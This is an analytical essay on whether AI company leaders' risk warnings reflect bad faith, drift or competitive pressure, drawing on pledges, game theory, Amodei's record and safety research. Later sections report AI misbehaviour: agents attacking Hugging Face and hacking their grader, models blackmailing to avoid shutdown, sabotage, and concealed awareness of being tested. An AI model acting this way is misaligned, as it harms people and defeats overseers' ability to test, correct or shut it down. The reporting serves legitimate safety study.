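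An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 disputed this picture, replying to Ellen that many of his factual claims were wrong, that his essay was one-sided, and that they would otherwise have quit and spoken out years ago. Before joining, the employee had written down some conditions for leaving, and they added others when new subjects came up. Later additions included a severe or wilful breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, misleading the public about that policy, and abolishing the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. The trust has no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors. The employee also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as reasons to stay.

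Writing down your limits in advance is a sensible defence against drift, but it works only if the wording leaves little room for interpretation later. Another commenter asked what could count as a breach if Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of the policy didn't, since a company that can amend its rules never has to break them. The commenter worried that the condition amounted to the employee's overall opinion of Anthropic, which could itself drift.

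There is some testimony that the atmosphere affects people. Ivan Vendrov, a former Anthropic employee who is friendly to the company, recalls in *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026) a "fear-greed complex" that paralysed him there three years earlier. He now finds it all over the San Francisco Bay Area, where he thinks people have nearly stopped thinking clearly. This is one person's impression. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic, partly because he expected a stake to bias what he thought and said about the company.

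### What the founders and employees own

Anthropic's seven founders now have very large financial stakes in the company. Each holds about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In October 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) put their combined holdings at about $99 billion. A month later Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, which made each founder's holding worth nearly $20 billion. *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (Lake, 2026) gives $23.3 billion for Clark, which matches the first day's closing price.

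All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

| Share price | One founder's 240 million shares | Left after giving away 80% |
|---|---|---|
| $83 (offer price) | $19.9 billion | $4.0 billion |
| $97.17 (end of first day) | $23.3 billion | $4.7 billion |
| $124.50 (50% above the offer) | $29.9 billion | $6.0 billion |

The pledges come to about $112 billion at the offer price, but nobody can enforce them. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its filing with the US securities regulator. The founders have not settled when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. They also can't sell most of their shares for some time after the flotation, in some cases up to a year, so outsiders won't soon learn whether they will keep their promises.

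Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees will become millionaires too, although many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. About half the staff take part in a donation programme, in which Anthropic matches share pledges three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion, which would bring in roughly another $53 billion from the company at a share price of $95. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund, and its board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% the company's value rises above a set baseline.

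All this is fairly good evidence against simple greed. Pollard reports that Kaplan and Amodei discussed which charities do the most good as doctoral students, long before either had much to give. A founder who keeps the pledge will still have about $4 billion, but the difference between $4 billion and $20 billion probably matters little for anyone's comfort.

The pledges do much less to rule out drift. Someone who plans to give away 80% of a fortune can do more good if the shares go up, and an employee whose gift the company matches three to one has four shares going to charity for each one pledged. A donor who cares about malaria or AI safety therefore has a moral reason to want Anthropic to be worth more. Jaan Tallinn, another early investor, has a policy of roughly investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, and he says his giving rises and falls with his wealth. He concedes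 that the usual criticism, that people worried about AI shouldn't invest in it, is fair from at least one philosophical standpoint. This doesn't make the donations bad, but it does mean that generous people aren't immune to the pressure of a share price and may find it easier to give in to.

### When competition decides

Nick Couldry accepts that the fears of people inside the companies are "not hype", and blames the system they work in. In Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), he discusses a September 2026 essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki warned that researchers were losing the ability to judge what models are doing by reading their written reasoning. He also expected recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Yet he called only for pacing, which means deliberately slowing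 progress without halting it, and wrote that self-improvement was "the only way to remain at the AI frontier". Couldry points out that Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, both frightened, recommended much the same thing. The same evidence may have persuaded them both. But Anthropic researchers had warned in 2022, when the company was a year old, that profit and prestige would push developers to release large models without knowing what they could do.

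The prisoner's dilemma shows how this can happen to people who would all rather slow down. Two companies, A and B, each choose to go slow or fast. The numbers are their payoffs in whatever they care about, with A's listed first.

| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B goes slow, A gets 3 by going slow and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going slow and 2 by going fast. So A gains 1 by going fast whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both therefore go fast and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had gone slow.

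Now suppose A has a leader who cares about safety and adds 2 to the value of going slow. Going slow is now worth 5 to A if B goes slow and 3 if B goes fast, while going fast is still worth 4 and 2, so A goes slow whatever B does. B's payoffs haven't changed, so it still goes fast, and it now gets 4 instead of 2. A's leader values the result at 3, but 2 of that comes from caring about safety. A's investors count only the remaining 1, which is half of what they would have earned if A had also gone fast.

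In a single round, then, the leader's values do change what A does. The argument that competition overrides those values depends on repeated rounds. After five such rounds, A's investors have 5 and B's have 20. A has trouble paying for chips and keeping staff, and its board may start looking for another chief executive. A leader who sees this coming may decide to go fast to stay in the race, and A then behaves as it would under a leader who didn't care about safety.

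A government can change the result by imposing a penalty of 2 on any company that goes fast. Going fast is then worth 2 if the other company goes slow and 0 if the other also goes fast, so both companies go slow and get 3 each, whatever their leaders believe. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect.

Companies might both go slow without a government making them if they play repeatedly and can see each other's moves. Suppose each promises to go slow until the other goes fast, and to go fast from then on. Let *d* be the weight a company gives to each round compared with the one before it. Keeping the promise is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Breaking it earns 4 once and 2 in every later round, for a total of 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). The promise holds if *d* is at least one half. But a company that expects recursive self-improvement to give the first company to reach it a decisive lead will care very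 little about later rounds, so an agreement may fail just when it is most needed. Karnofsky's doubt also applies, because B has no reason to make the promise if it would rather race than have both companies slow down.

Dave Karpf has spent years analyzing manifestos by technology executives, and he is unusually generous to Amodei's. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but doesn't think this helps much. He argues that the pursuit of money shapes emerging technologies, and that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat" to commercial ambition, since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the flotation. Amodei proposed outside evaluators in every frontier company, common standards among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Karpf likes these ideas in the abstract, but says they all benefit Anthropic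 and expects the company to revise them when they get in its way.

Karpf's main objection is about enforcement. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf answers that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose large fines. Without that government backing, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He would prefer regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission to hold AI companies liable for harm rather than trust their promises.

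That seems right but incomplete, and Karpf is a little unfair to Amodei, who has also asked the US government to regulate the industry. The Washington Examiner attacks Amodei for wanting to give the government too much power over which models reach the public, while Karpf attacks him for trusting companies to regulate themselves. Both can be partly right, because Amodei has asked for several different things. The game also makes enforcement look easier than it is. Enforcement works only if the government can see who is going fast and isn't itself racing another government.

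Competition doesn't explain everything. Couldry concedes that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had been about to release. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its flotation, and Karpf notes that it had already reported two consecutive profitable quarters. A company in that position has more freedom than a start-up that might not survive a bad year. But Anthropic may still have very little time to spare. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects its lead to be less than a month when it most needs time for alignment research.

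### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Private documents are the best test of bad faith. If the warnings are marketing, executives should sound much calmer in internal messages than they do in public. Amodei's emails at OpenAI are evidence against bad faith, because he argued about arms races and commercial pressure in private. But those emails are old, and internal messages from Anthropic's years as a large business, especially from the weeks before a major release, would be better evidence than another essay.

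Those messages would still look sincere if the leaders had drifted, so detecting drift takes a different kind of evidence. New information about AI should sometimes be inconvenient for Anthropic. If its leaders change their minds often, and nearly always towards whatever suits the business, they are probably not just following the evidence. Outsiders can check this more easily when the leaders wrote down a commitment beforehand, such as a threshold for pausing, because they can see whether the company kept to it or changed it.

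Criticism from people who leave is weaker evidence of drift than it seems. If drift occurs, people should become more critical once they no longer have shares or colleagues to protect, but people who already have doubts are also more likely to leave. Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and publicly backed Coxon's warning, putting the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. His job there evidently didn't stop him from seeing a large risk. If drift has affected people at the company, it may have changed what they think they should do about the risk more than how large they think it is.

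If competition determines how much priority safety gets, companies with very different leaders should make similar choices under similar pressure, and a single company should become more careful when the pressure eases. A long lead, a large cash reserve, or a law that binds every developer would test this. Leaders who are kept from prioritizing safety only by competition should welcome a strict law even if it burdens their own company heavily. Cynical leaders would prefer rules that burden competitors more. A leader whose priorities have drifted is harder to predict, but would probably object sincerely and in detail to the clauses that hurt the company. Asking for regulation is weak evidence of a leader's motives, because both an honest leader in a bad race and an incumbent protecting its position might do it.

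Decisions that cost money are harder to fake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits Anthropic with some good choices made at substantial cost and finds others deeply disappointing. A few expensive choices make pure bad faith unlikely. They are weaker evidence against drift or competitive pressure, since a company under either can still afford to do the right thing when the price is low compared with its revenue. A sacrifice large enough to let a rival overtake Anthropic would be much stronger evidence, particularly if Anthropic stuck to its decision after the rival had pulled ahead.

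## Whether their public views changed in office

If running a company gradually distorts a person's judgement, their public statements ought to show it. Amodei has an unusually long record of such statements. He argued about AI risk as a biophysics researcher in 2013, as an OpenAI employee in 2017 and as a chief executive from 2021 onwards. Dated statements can show whether he changed his mind, but they are much less useful for working out why, because his audience changed with his job and people choose their words differently for a Senate committee and for a podcast.

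| Amodei in | Chance of catastrophe | How soon | Slowing down | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | Possible, but familiar scenarios look implausible | Human-like machine vision in perhaps 10–20 years | — | Easy to rally people behind safety |
| July 2017 | Extinction is a "tail risk" | AGI is certain eventually | May only postpone the hard part | Mostly a subject for others |
| 2023 | 10–25% | Dangerous scientific skills in 2–3 years | May be a necessary result of safety tests | Mandatory tests before release |
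| 2024–25 | 25% | Powerful AI as early as 2026 | — | Transparency rules |
| June 2026 | Serious risks have arrived | Powerful AI likely after another year or two of scaling | — | Mandatory tests, with a power to block release |
| September–November 2026 | Very small, if people make the right choices | Agents able to seize the internet in 6–12 months | Slow down, but don't stop or pause | A law that also limits speed |

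### From a tail risk to 25%

In October 2013 Amodei, Steinhardt and Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and a colleague from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to question its strategy. Alexander cites the edited transcript (MIRI 2014) as evidence that today's AI leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. Amodei was discussing the danger by then, but he was one of the sceptics at the meeting, so Alexander is wrong to say "exact same".

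Yudkowsky described an AI that makes people happy by making them smile and then, once powerful enough, covers everything in tiny smiling faces. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI". He suggested that many systems capable of ending the world would understand it so poorly that they would break down first. According to a summary that all the participants approved, also from MIRI (2014), he and Steinhardt believed that it shouldn't be too hard to examine the internal state of a question-answering AI. Yudkowsky expected it to be hard. Ten years later Amodei told senators that it was hard to find all of a model's bad behaviour without first releasing it widely. On that point he had moved towards Yudkowsky's view, though saying so did not help his company sell its models.

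By 2017 Amodei took the risk of human extinction more seriously. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), he saw no reason in principle why a powerful AGI couldn't destroy humanity if people handled safety badly enough, but he disagreed with those who considered this the likely outcome. He thought there was perhaps a better than even chance that how to make AGI safe would become clear as the technology got closer, and he compared his work to installing a fire alarm.

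According to jefftk's notes on another conversation that month, *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei thought the risk depended on how AGI arrived. If it took a long time, researchers would probably have learned how to give AI systems complex goals. If it came quickly, because existing methods needed only extensions and a lot of scaling, the risk would be much higher. He wrote his internal essay on the power of scale that same year. Together, the two documents imply that he should have become more worried each time a larger model worked.

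His estimates are consistent with that. In a podcast interview in October 2023, he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%. At an Axios event in September 2025, he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Some of the apparent rise since 2017 may be because the later figures also cover misuse and other disasters, not just an AGI that destroys humanity. But if the job had made him complacent, his estimate should have fallen, and there is no sign that it did.

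The 25% figure is hard to interpret alongside his claim in November 2026 that the right choices can make the risks very small. Both can be true if he doubts that everyone will make those choices. The figure would then partly reflect how he expects other people to act, and it wouldn't show how much of the danger he attributes to Anthropic's own models.

### How soon

Amodei's forecasts became more specific after he took charge of Anthropic. In 2013 he imagined that Google might build something with the visual ability of the human cortex in 10 or 20 years. Software matched people on a standard image-recognition test within about two years, though that test measures a narrower skill. In 2017 he was sure that AGI would come eventually but wouldn't say when.

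Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, gave the Senate a simple model of the speed of AI progress. The number of chips used to train a leading model was growing two to five times a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Multiplying these rates gives a combined increase of nearly 6 times a year at the low end (2 × 1.4 × 2) and 20 times at the high end (5 × 2 × 2). From trends like these, he concluded that within two to three years AI might be able to supply all the missing steps in making a biological weapon, unless developers added safeguards.

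Those three years ended in July 2026. A month earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber risks that had already arrived. This doesn't refute the 2023 warning, which was conditional, but he was still placing the danger in the near future. His date for powerful AI also moved slightly later. In an October 2024 essay, he thought it could come as early as 2026. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a 2026 interview, summarises his view as "just a few years away", and in June he expected it if scaling continued for another year or two.

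Forecasts that powerful AI will arrive soon help a company that needs investors to pay for computing power now. His were also roughly right about the direction of progress. In the June essay he noted that four years earlier models could hardly program, and that they now wrote most of the leading AI companies' software. Both the evidence and the company's interests supported short forecasts, so we can tell little from his forecasts about which he was following.

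### Why a pause made no sense and pacing does

Wiblin asked Amodei in 2017 whether it would be good for AI to arrive sooner. Amodei replied that, for safety alone, more time is always better. But he added that some of the hardest safety problems might be impossible to solve until the last couple of years before AGI, in which case a delay "just delays the crunch period". He also worried that world politics might get worse in the meantime. He said he couldn't control the speed of the whole field and wasn't trying to slow it down.

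In March 2023 an open letter called on AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei now says nobody could have used the time well, because the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks.

Two developments in 2026 changed Amodei's mind. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement, which he fears could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second development was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Nobody had asked them to attack it, and they also tried to hack the system that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei thinks an equally misaligned swarm with greater abilities could have been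 catastrophic. He also thinks that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei's case for pacing applies his 2017 argument to a specific date. If the hardest problems become solvable only near the end, delay is worth little early on but a great deal late. Someone who had heard only the 2017 interview could have predicted that he would oppose a pause on weak models and support a slowdown on strong ones, which is the best evidence that he was following a principle he held before he had a company. But the principle didn't define what counted as late, so he could decide when that point had come.

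Amodei's September essay also makes him seem further from supporting a slowdown in 2023 than he was. In it, he writes that "pausing or slowing" made little sense at the time. But in July 2023 he told the Senate that rigorous safety standards might well cause a substantial slowdown, and "that this may be a necessary outcome", though he hoped companies would instead compete to meet the standards. He may have meant to reject a pause for its own sake while accepting delays when models fail their tests.

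The change also happened quickly. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned against "doomerism", which he defined as more than the belief that doom is inevitable. A critical response, *On the Adolescence of Technology*, welcomed his statement of the risks but objected that he caricatured people who were more worried than he was. It interpreted his message as saying that AI might kill everyone, but that nobody should speak too plainly about it or ask for anything too costly. In June, Amodei wrote that much stricter rules might become necessary fairly soon, but that people shouldn't get ahead of themselves.

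In July he joined more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies in signing an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The AI Daily Brief. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that pacing would need, as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Two months later Amodei said that a slowdown must happen.

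In November Amodei again ruled out stopping or pausing AI development, which he thinks would favour authoritarian states and deny people its benefits. Under pacing, companies keep training models and progress still feels fast, but they spend longer on alignment and safeguards, and outside evaluators check that they have done so. Amodei hasn't moved towards the view that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. Someone who holds that view would say that pacing doesn't address the main problem, because more time helps only if the work can succeed within it.

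### Regulation, twice

In the 2013 conversation, Amodei and Karnofsky argued that it is fairly easy to get people to act on safety once they see a danger. Amodei pointed out that NASA took asteroids seriously, and he believed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. Yudkowsky thought governments could not understand AI. He was also sceptical of a theory that people would ignore the problem until a turning point when they agreed that powerful AI was imminent, and would then take it seriously. Amodei said he had offered that theory himself.

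He mentioned regulation only briefly in 2017. Many other people were already considering it and other near-term issues, so his small team concentrated on longer-range questions. He hoped to prevent an arms race mainly through personal ties. He said that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were friends and worked together, which reduced the chance of conflict, but admitted that this would be hard to extend to many organisations. He later left OpenAI because he no longer trusted its leaders, which gave him good reason to stop relying on personal ties. By 2026 he was asking for government support and outside verification.

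In July 2023 he suggested to Congress that legislation should require new models to pass safety tests during training and again before release. In his spoken evidence, he added that third parties and national security experts in government should carry out some of the tests (reproduced in Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He compared the models to cars and aeroplanes, which are useful but can kill people if badly designed.

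In June 2026 Amodei asked for much the same thing, using the same comparison, but he presents this as a step beyond what had been sensible before. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so early laws might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore concluded that the right approach at the time was transparency, with developers disclosing their safety procedures and tests and reporting serious incidents. He adds that such measures weren't enough but "felt like all that was possible".

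This leaves out that he had already asked for compulsory tests in 2023. His position went from binding rules to disclosure and back to binding rules, while the models kept becoming more capable. Growing evidence of danger can explain why he returned to binding rules, but not why he moved away from them. The immaturity of safety testing doesn't explain that move well either, because he recommended mandatory tests in the same document where he told the Senate that the science was in its infancy.

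The remaining explanations are political and commercial. Amodei gives the political one, saying that most policymakers and companies saw AI as something like the latest consumer app and would accept only light regulation. If so, it was sensible to ask for rules that could pass. But Anthropic also grew from a small company into a very large one during these years, and weaker rules suited it. Of all his changes of position, this one fits the commercial explanation best, though it doesn't rule out the political one.

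His 2013 theory has held up reasonably well. He writes that the evidence of AI's power and risks became undeniable in the first half of 2026, and that policymakers grew more willing to act. His main example of what persuaded them is Claude Mythos Preview, a model his own company built.

### Legg, Sutskever and Leike

Shane Legg's views on timing have barely changed in 15 years. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind, he wrote that people should prepare for superintelligent machines even if the chance of building them soon was small. In a 2011 LessWrong interview, he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 and called AI his number one risk for the century. He put the chance of it wiping out humanity soon after reaching human level at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and said that nobody had a good estimate.

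Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2023 Legg signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In late November 2026 he put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. He defines minimal AGI as AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, which may differ from what he meant by human-level AI in 2011. Even so, neither the sale to Google nor the boom after ChatGPT seems to have moved his central date much. This shows that senior people can keep a forecast steady when their circumstances change a lot, though Legg advises on research and doesn't have to raise money for it.

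Sutskever's public views have changed more. In July 2023, when he and Leike announced OpenAI's Superalignment team, they wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. A year later he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to build a safe superintelligence and release nothing before it. The founders said this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. They also planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure safety stayed ahead.

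In a podcast interview in November 2025, some months after becoming chief executive, Sutskever said he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually. He argued that people find it hard to imagine powerful AI until they have seen it, and that seeing it would make companies and governments more careful. He thought even a company going straight for superintelligence would release it in steps. He also expected it to take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person and then surpasses human ability.

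The support for gradual release could have a commercial motive, since releasing products is how companies make money. The longer forecast is harder to explain that way, because an investor who has paid for a direct route to superintelligence won't want to hear that it may take 20 years. The two changes also fit together without any commercial motive, because showing the public nothing makes less sense when the wait is longer.

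Leike's public optimism about alignment predates his move to Anthropic. In December 2022, while still at OpenAI, he published an essay explaining why he was optimistic about its approach to alignment. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that building machines smarter than people is inherently dangerous and that safety at OpenAI had taken "a backseat to shiny products". His complaint was about whether the company would do the work, and he didn't say the work was hopeless. In January 2026, after more than a year at Anthropic, he published another essay arguing that alignment was not solved but increasingly looked solvable. Given his earlier optimism, that essay isn't clear evidence that moving to a better or more valuable company changed his views.

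Leike's optimism therefore came before his resignation and his new job. This is closer to a selection effect than to a change in his views, because a researcher who thinks alignment is unachievable has little reason to lead an alignment team at a company racing to build stronger models.

### The essay and the share sale

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" over the weekend of 12–13 September 2026, about ten weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Randall (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that the company was seeking a $2 trillion valuation at the time. Karpf points out that Anthropic was also winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market.

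The date of Amodei's September essay is weaker evidence than it seems that the flotation influenced his views. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic filed a draft for the flotation in early June and released Claude Fable 5 in the same week as that month's essay. Amodei published that major essay near the start of a run-up that lasted more than five months, signed the letter in July and published again in September, so almost anything he said about AI policy in those months would have come shortly before the flotation. The attack on Hugging Face also happened in July, about two months before his September essay. He had known in June that AI was writing most of the companies' code and hadn't asked for a slowdown then, so the attack is a plausible reason for the change.

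The content of Amodei's proposal is more informative than its timing. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leading company would keep its lead if all developers slowed down together, which makes a call for slower progress less odd as a message to people about to buy shares in a fast-growing company. The plan committed Anthropic to act alone only in letting outside evaluators work inside the company, while the industry would adopt the limits on speed together.

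His view in 2023 that a pause was pointless isn't strong evidence that he was acting in Anthropic's commercial interest, though his whole record can look self-serving. Anthropic was behind OpenAI then, and ahead in 2026, when he wanted to slow down. But the pause proposed in the 2023 letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so it would have held OpenAI in place while Anthropic caught up. It would also have made it harder for Anthropic to raise money for a much larger model. Commercial interest could therefore have explained either support for the pause or opposition to it.

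*Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Sam Altman supported Amodei's proposal as OpenAI moved its own flotation into 2027, and Randall quotes Altman as calling a listing "ill-advised". Amodei, who came from alignment research, thus went ahead with a share sale while Altman, who came from business, waited. This is weak evidence that their backgrounds mattered, because OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to delay. But it does show that a frontier company could put off going public that autumn, and that Anthropic chose not to.

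Amodei has not changed his conclusion that he should keep building AI. In 2023 he told the Senate that he was building a technology he feared because its benefits would be profound, because stopping would hand it to adversaries, and because working at the frontier helps people find remedies for its dangers. By his own account, the idea that frontier work helps find remedies already prevailed at OpenAI in 2017, so he didn't invent it to justify Anthropic. In November 2026 he was still giving the first two reasons, although faster progress and the July attack had changed his mind about almost everything else. The evidence may never have pointed towards stopping, but this is also the one belief he couldn't give up and remain chief executive, so it is the one on which outsiders have most reason to want someone else's opinion.

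## What safety research they funded and what it produced

Amodei argues that building frontier models helps people find remedies for the models' dangers. If he is right, it matters how much of a company's staff and computing power goes into looking for those remedies. In 2023 OpenAI made an unusually specific promise about this, and within a year both leaders of the team that depended on it had left.

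### The 20% pledge

Sutskever and Leike set out their plan for the Superalignment team in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They wanted to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. They would build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years.

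That wording was ambiguous. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to one person familiar with the team, nobody ever told the team how to work out the share. The promise could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first with most of the total coming in the fourth year. The words "secured to date" also tied the promise to what OpenAI had in July 2023, however much it acquired later.

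Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and that amount doubled each year, for a total of 1,500 units over four years. These numbers are invented, but doubling is the low end of the annual growth in training chips that Amodei described to the Senate that same month.

| Reading of the pledge | Units in first year | Units over four years | Share of the four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
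| 20 units every year | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5 units every year | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1 | 20 | 1.3% |

On two of these readings, OpenAI could have met the terms of its promise while devoting little more than 1% of its computing power to a problem it said could lead to human extinction.

About six people told Kahn that the team never got close to 20% of the July 2023 amount. It received far less in the quarterly budget, and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget meetings. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. His sources were anonymous, but their account fits what Leike said publicly. OODA Loop also cites a team member as saying that OpenAI often denied requests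 for even a fraction of the promised amount, though this person may be one of Kahn's sources.

OpenAI has two possible defenses, but neither explains why it turned down the extra requests. It could say that it promised the computing power for work on the problem and not only for this team, since it said in the announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. It could also say that most of the total was due later, though it closed the team with more than three of the four years left.

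Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left. He wrote that he had been "disagreeing with OpenAI leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for crucial research. He ended by telling OpenAI's staff that he believed they could still change its culture (Goldman, 2024). The company then broke up the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. Fortune (2024) names eight more researchers who left, including Schulman and Jan Hendrik Kirchner. The team had published experiments in which a weaker AI model successfully supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

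Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after Sutskever voted to remove Altman in November 2023, while another said it had troubled the team from the start. Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to get it chips, and he never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. He and Leike chose what to research but had to ask other executives for the resources. The episode therefore supports Amodei's decision to start a company where people worried about safety would control the budget, but it can't show how such people would use that control.

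### What Anthropic has found

Anthropic lists 51 articles by its alignment team, 35 by its interpretability team and 38 by its frontier red team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. Other staff develop safeguards, such as Constitutional Classifiers, which block dangerous requests.

Interpretability is the attempt to understand what happens inside a model. In a 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that he hoped researchers would succeed at it before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent method that uses two copies of a language model. One copy takes an activation, a long list of numbers that encodes the model's internal state, and describes it in words. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train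 both copies to make the reconstruction as close as possible, so the description has to carry information about the original state.

When Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This is a problem because Anthropic relies on tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better there than elsewhere. The method's training rewards a close reconstruction but doesn't directly check that the description is true, so the researchers used other methods to confirm their findings.

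The alignment team has worked on a more visible problem. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Leike and Olah, investigates what kind of training would stop this. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different sets of extra training examples and measured how often it then chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The sizes below are in tokens, the pieces of words that language models process.

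| Extra training | Size | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 22% |
| An AI resists a similar temptation | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, but the AI explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with explanations | About 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice examples worked as well as the largest set, although they contained one twenty-eighth as much text and looked much less like the test. To make them, Claude invented a person with a difficult problem, drafted a reply, and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the final rewrite, the misconduct rate was 19%, so nearly all the benefit came from the quality of the reasoning. In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about the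 constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Training on scenarios that resemble the test can also hide a problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and the model then almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

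Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which showed that some methods carry over to new situations much better than others, though the tests were limited and the models were older. Anthropic seems to have become good at correcting failures it knows about, but it can't yet rely on those corrections to prevent failures it hasn't found.

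Anthropic has also built a limited version of the automated researcher that Sutskever and Leike planned at OpenAI. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested AI agents on ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. Kirchner was one of the researchers who left OpenAI in 2024. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model with it for about half an hour on a single chip, and used the test scores to improve the method. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

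The agents could make progress because they could use public tests to check whether a method worked. OpenAI's 2023 plan addressed a harder situation, in which people can't reliably judge what the AI has done. Anthropic cautions that its tests only approximate real misbehaviour, and that nobody checked whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

Evan Hubinger gave a similarly mixed assessment in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He considered most current models fairly well aligned but was very worried about future ones. He had written the original version for colleagues at Anthropic about a month earlier, which is some evidence that people there discuss the danger privately as well as publicly.

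### A shorter horizon

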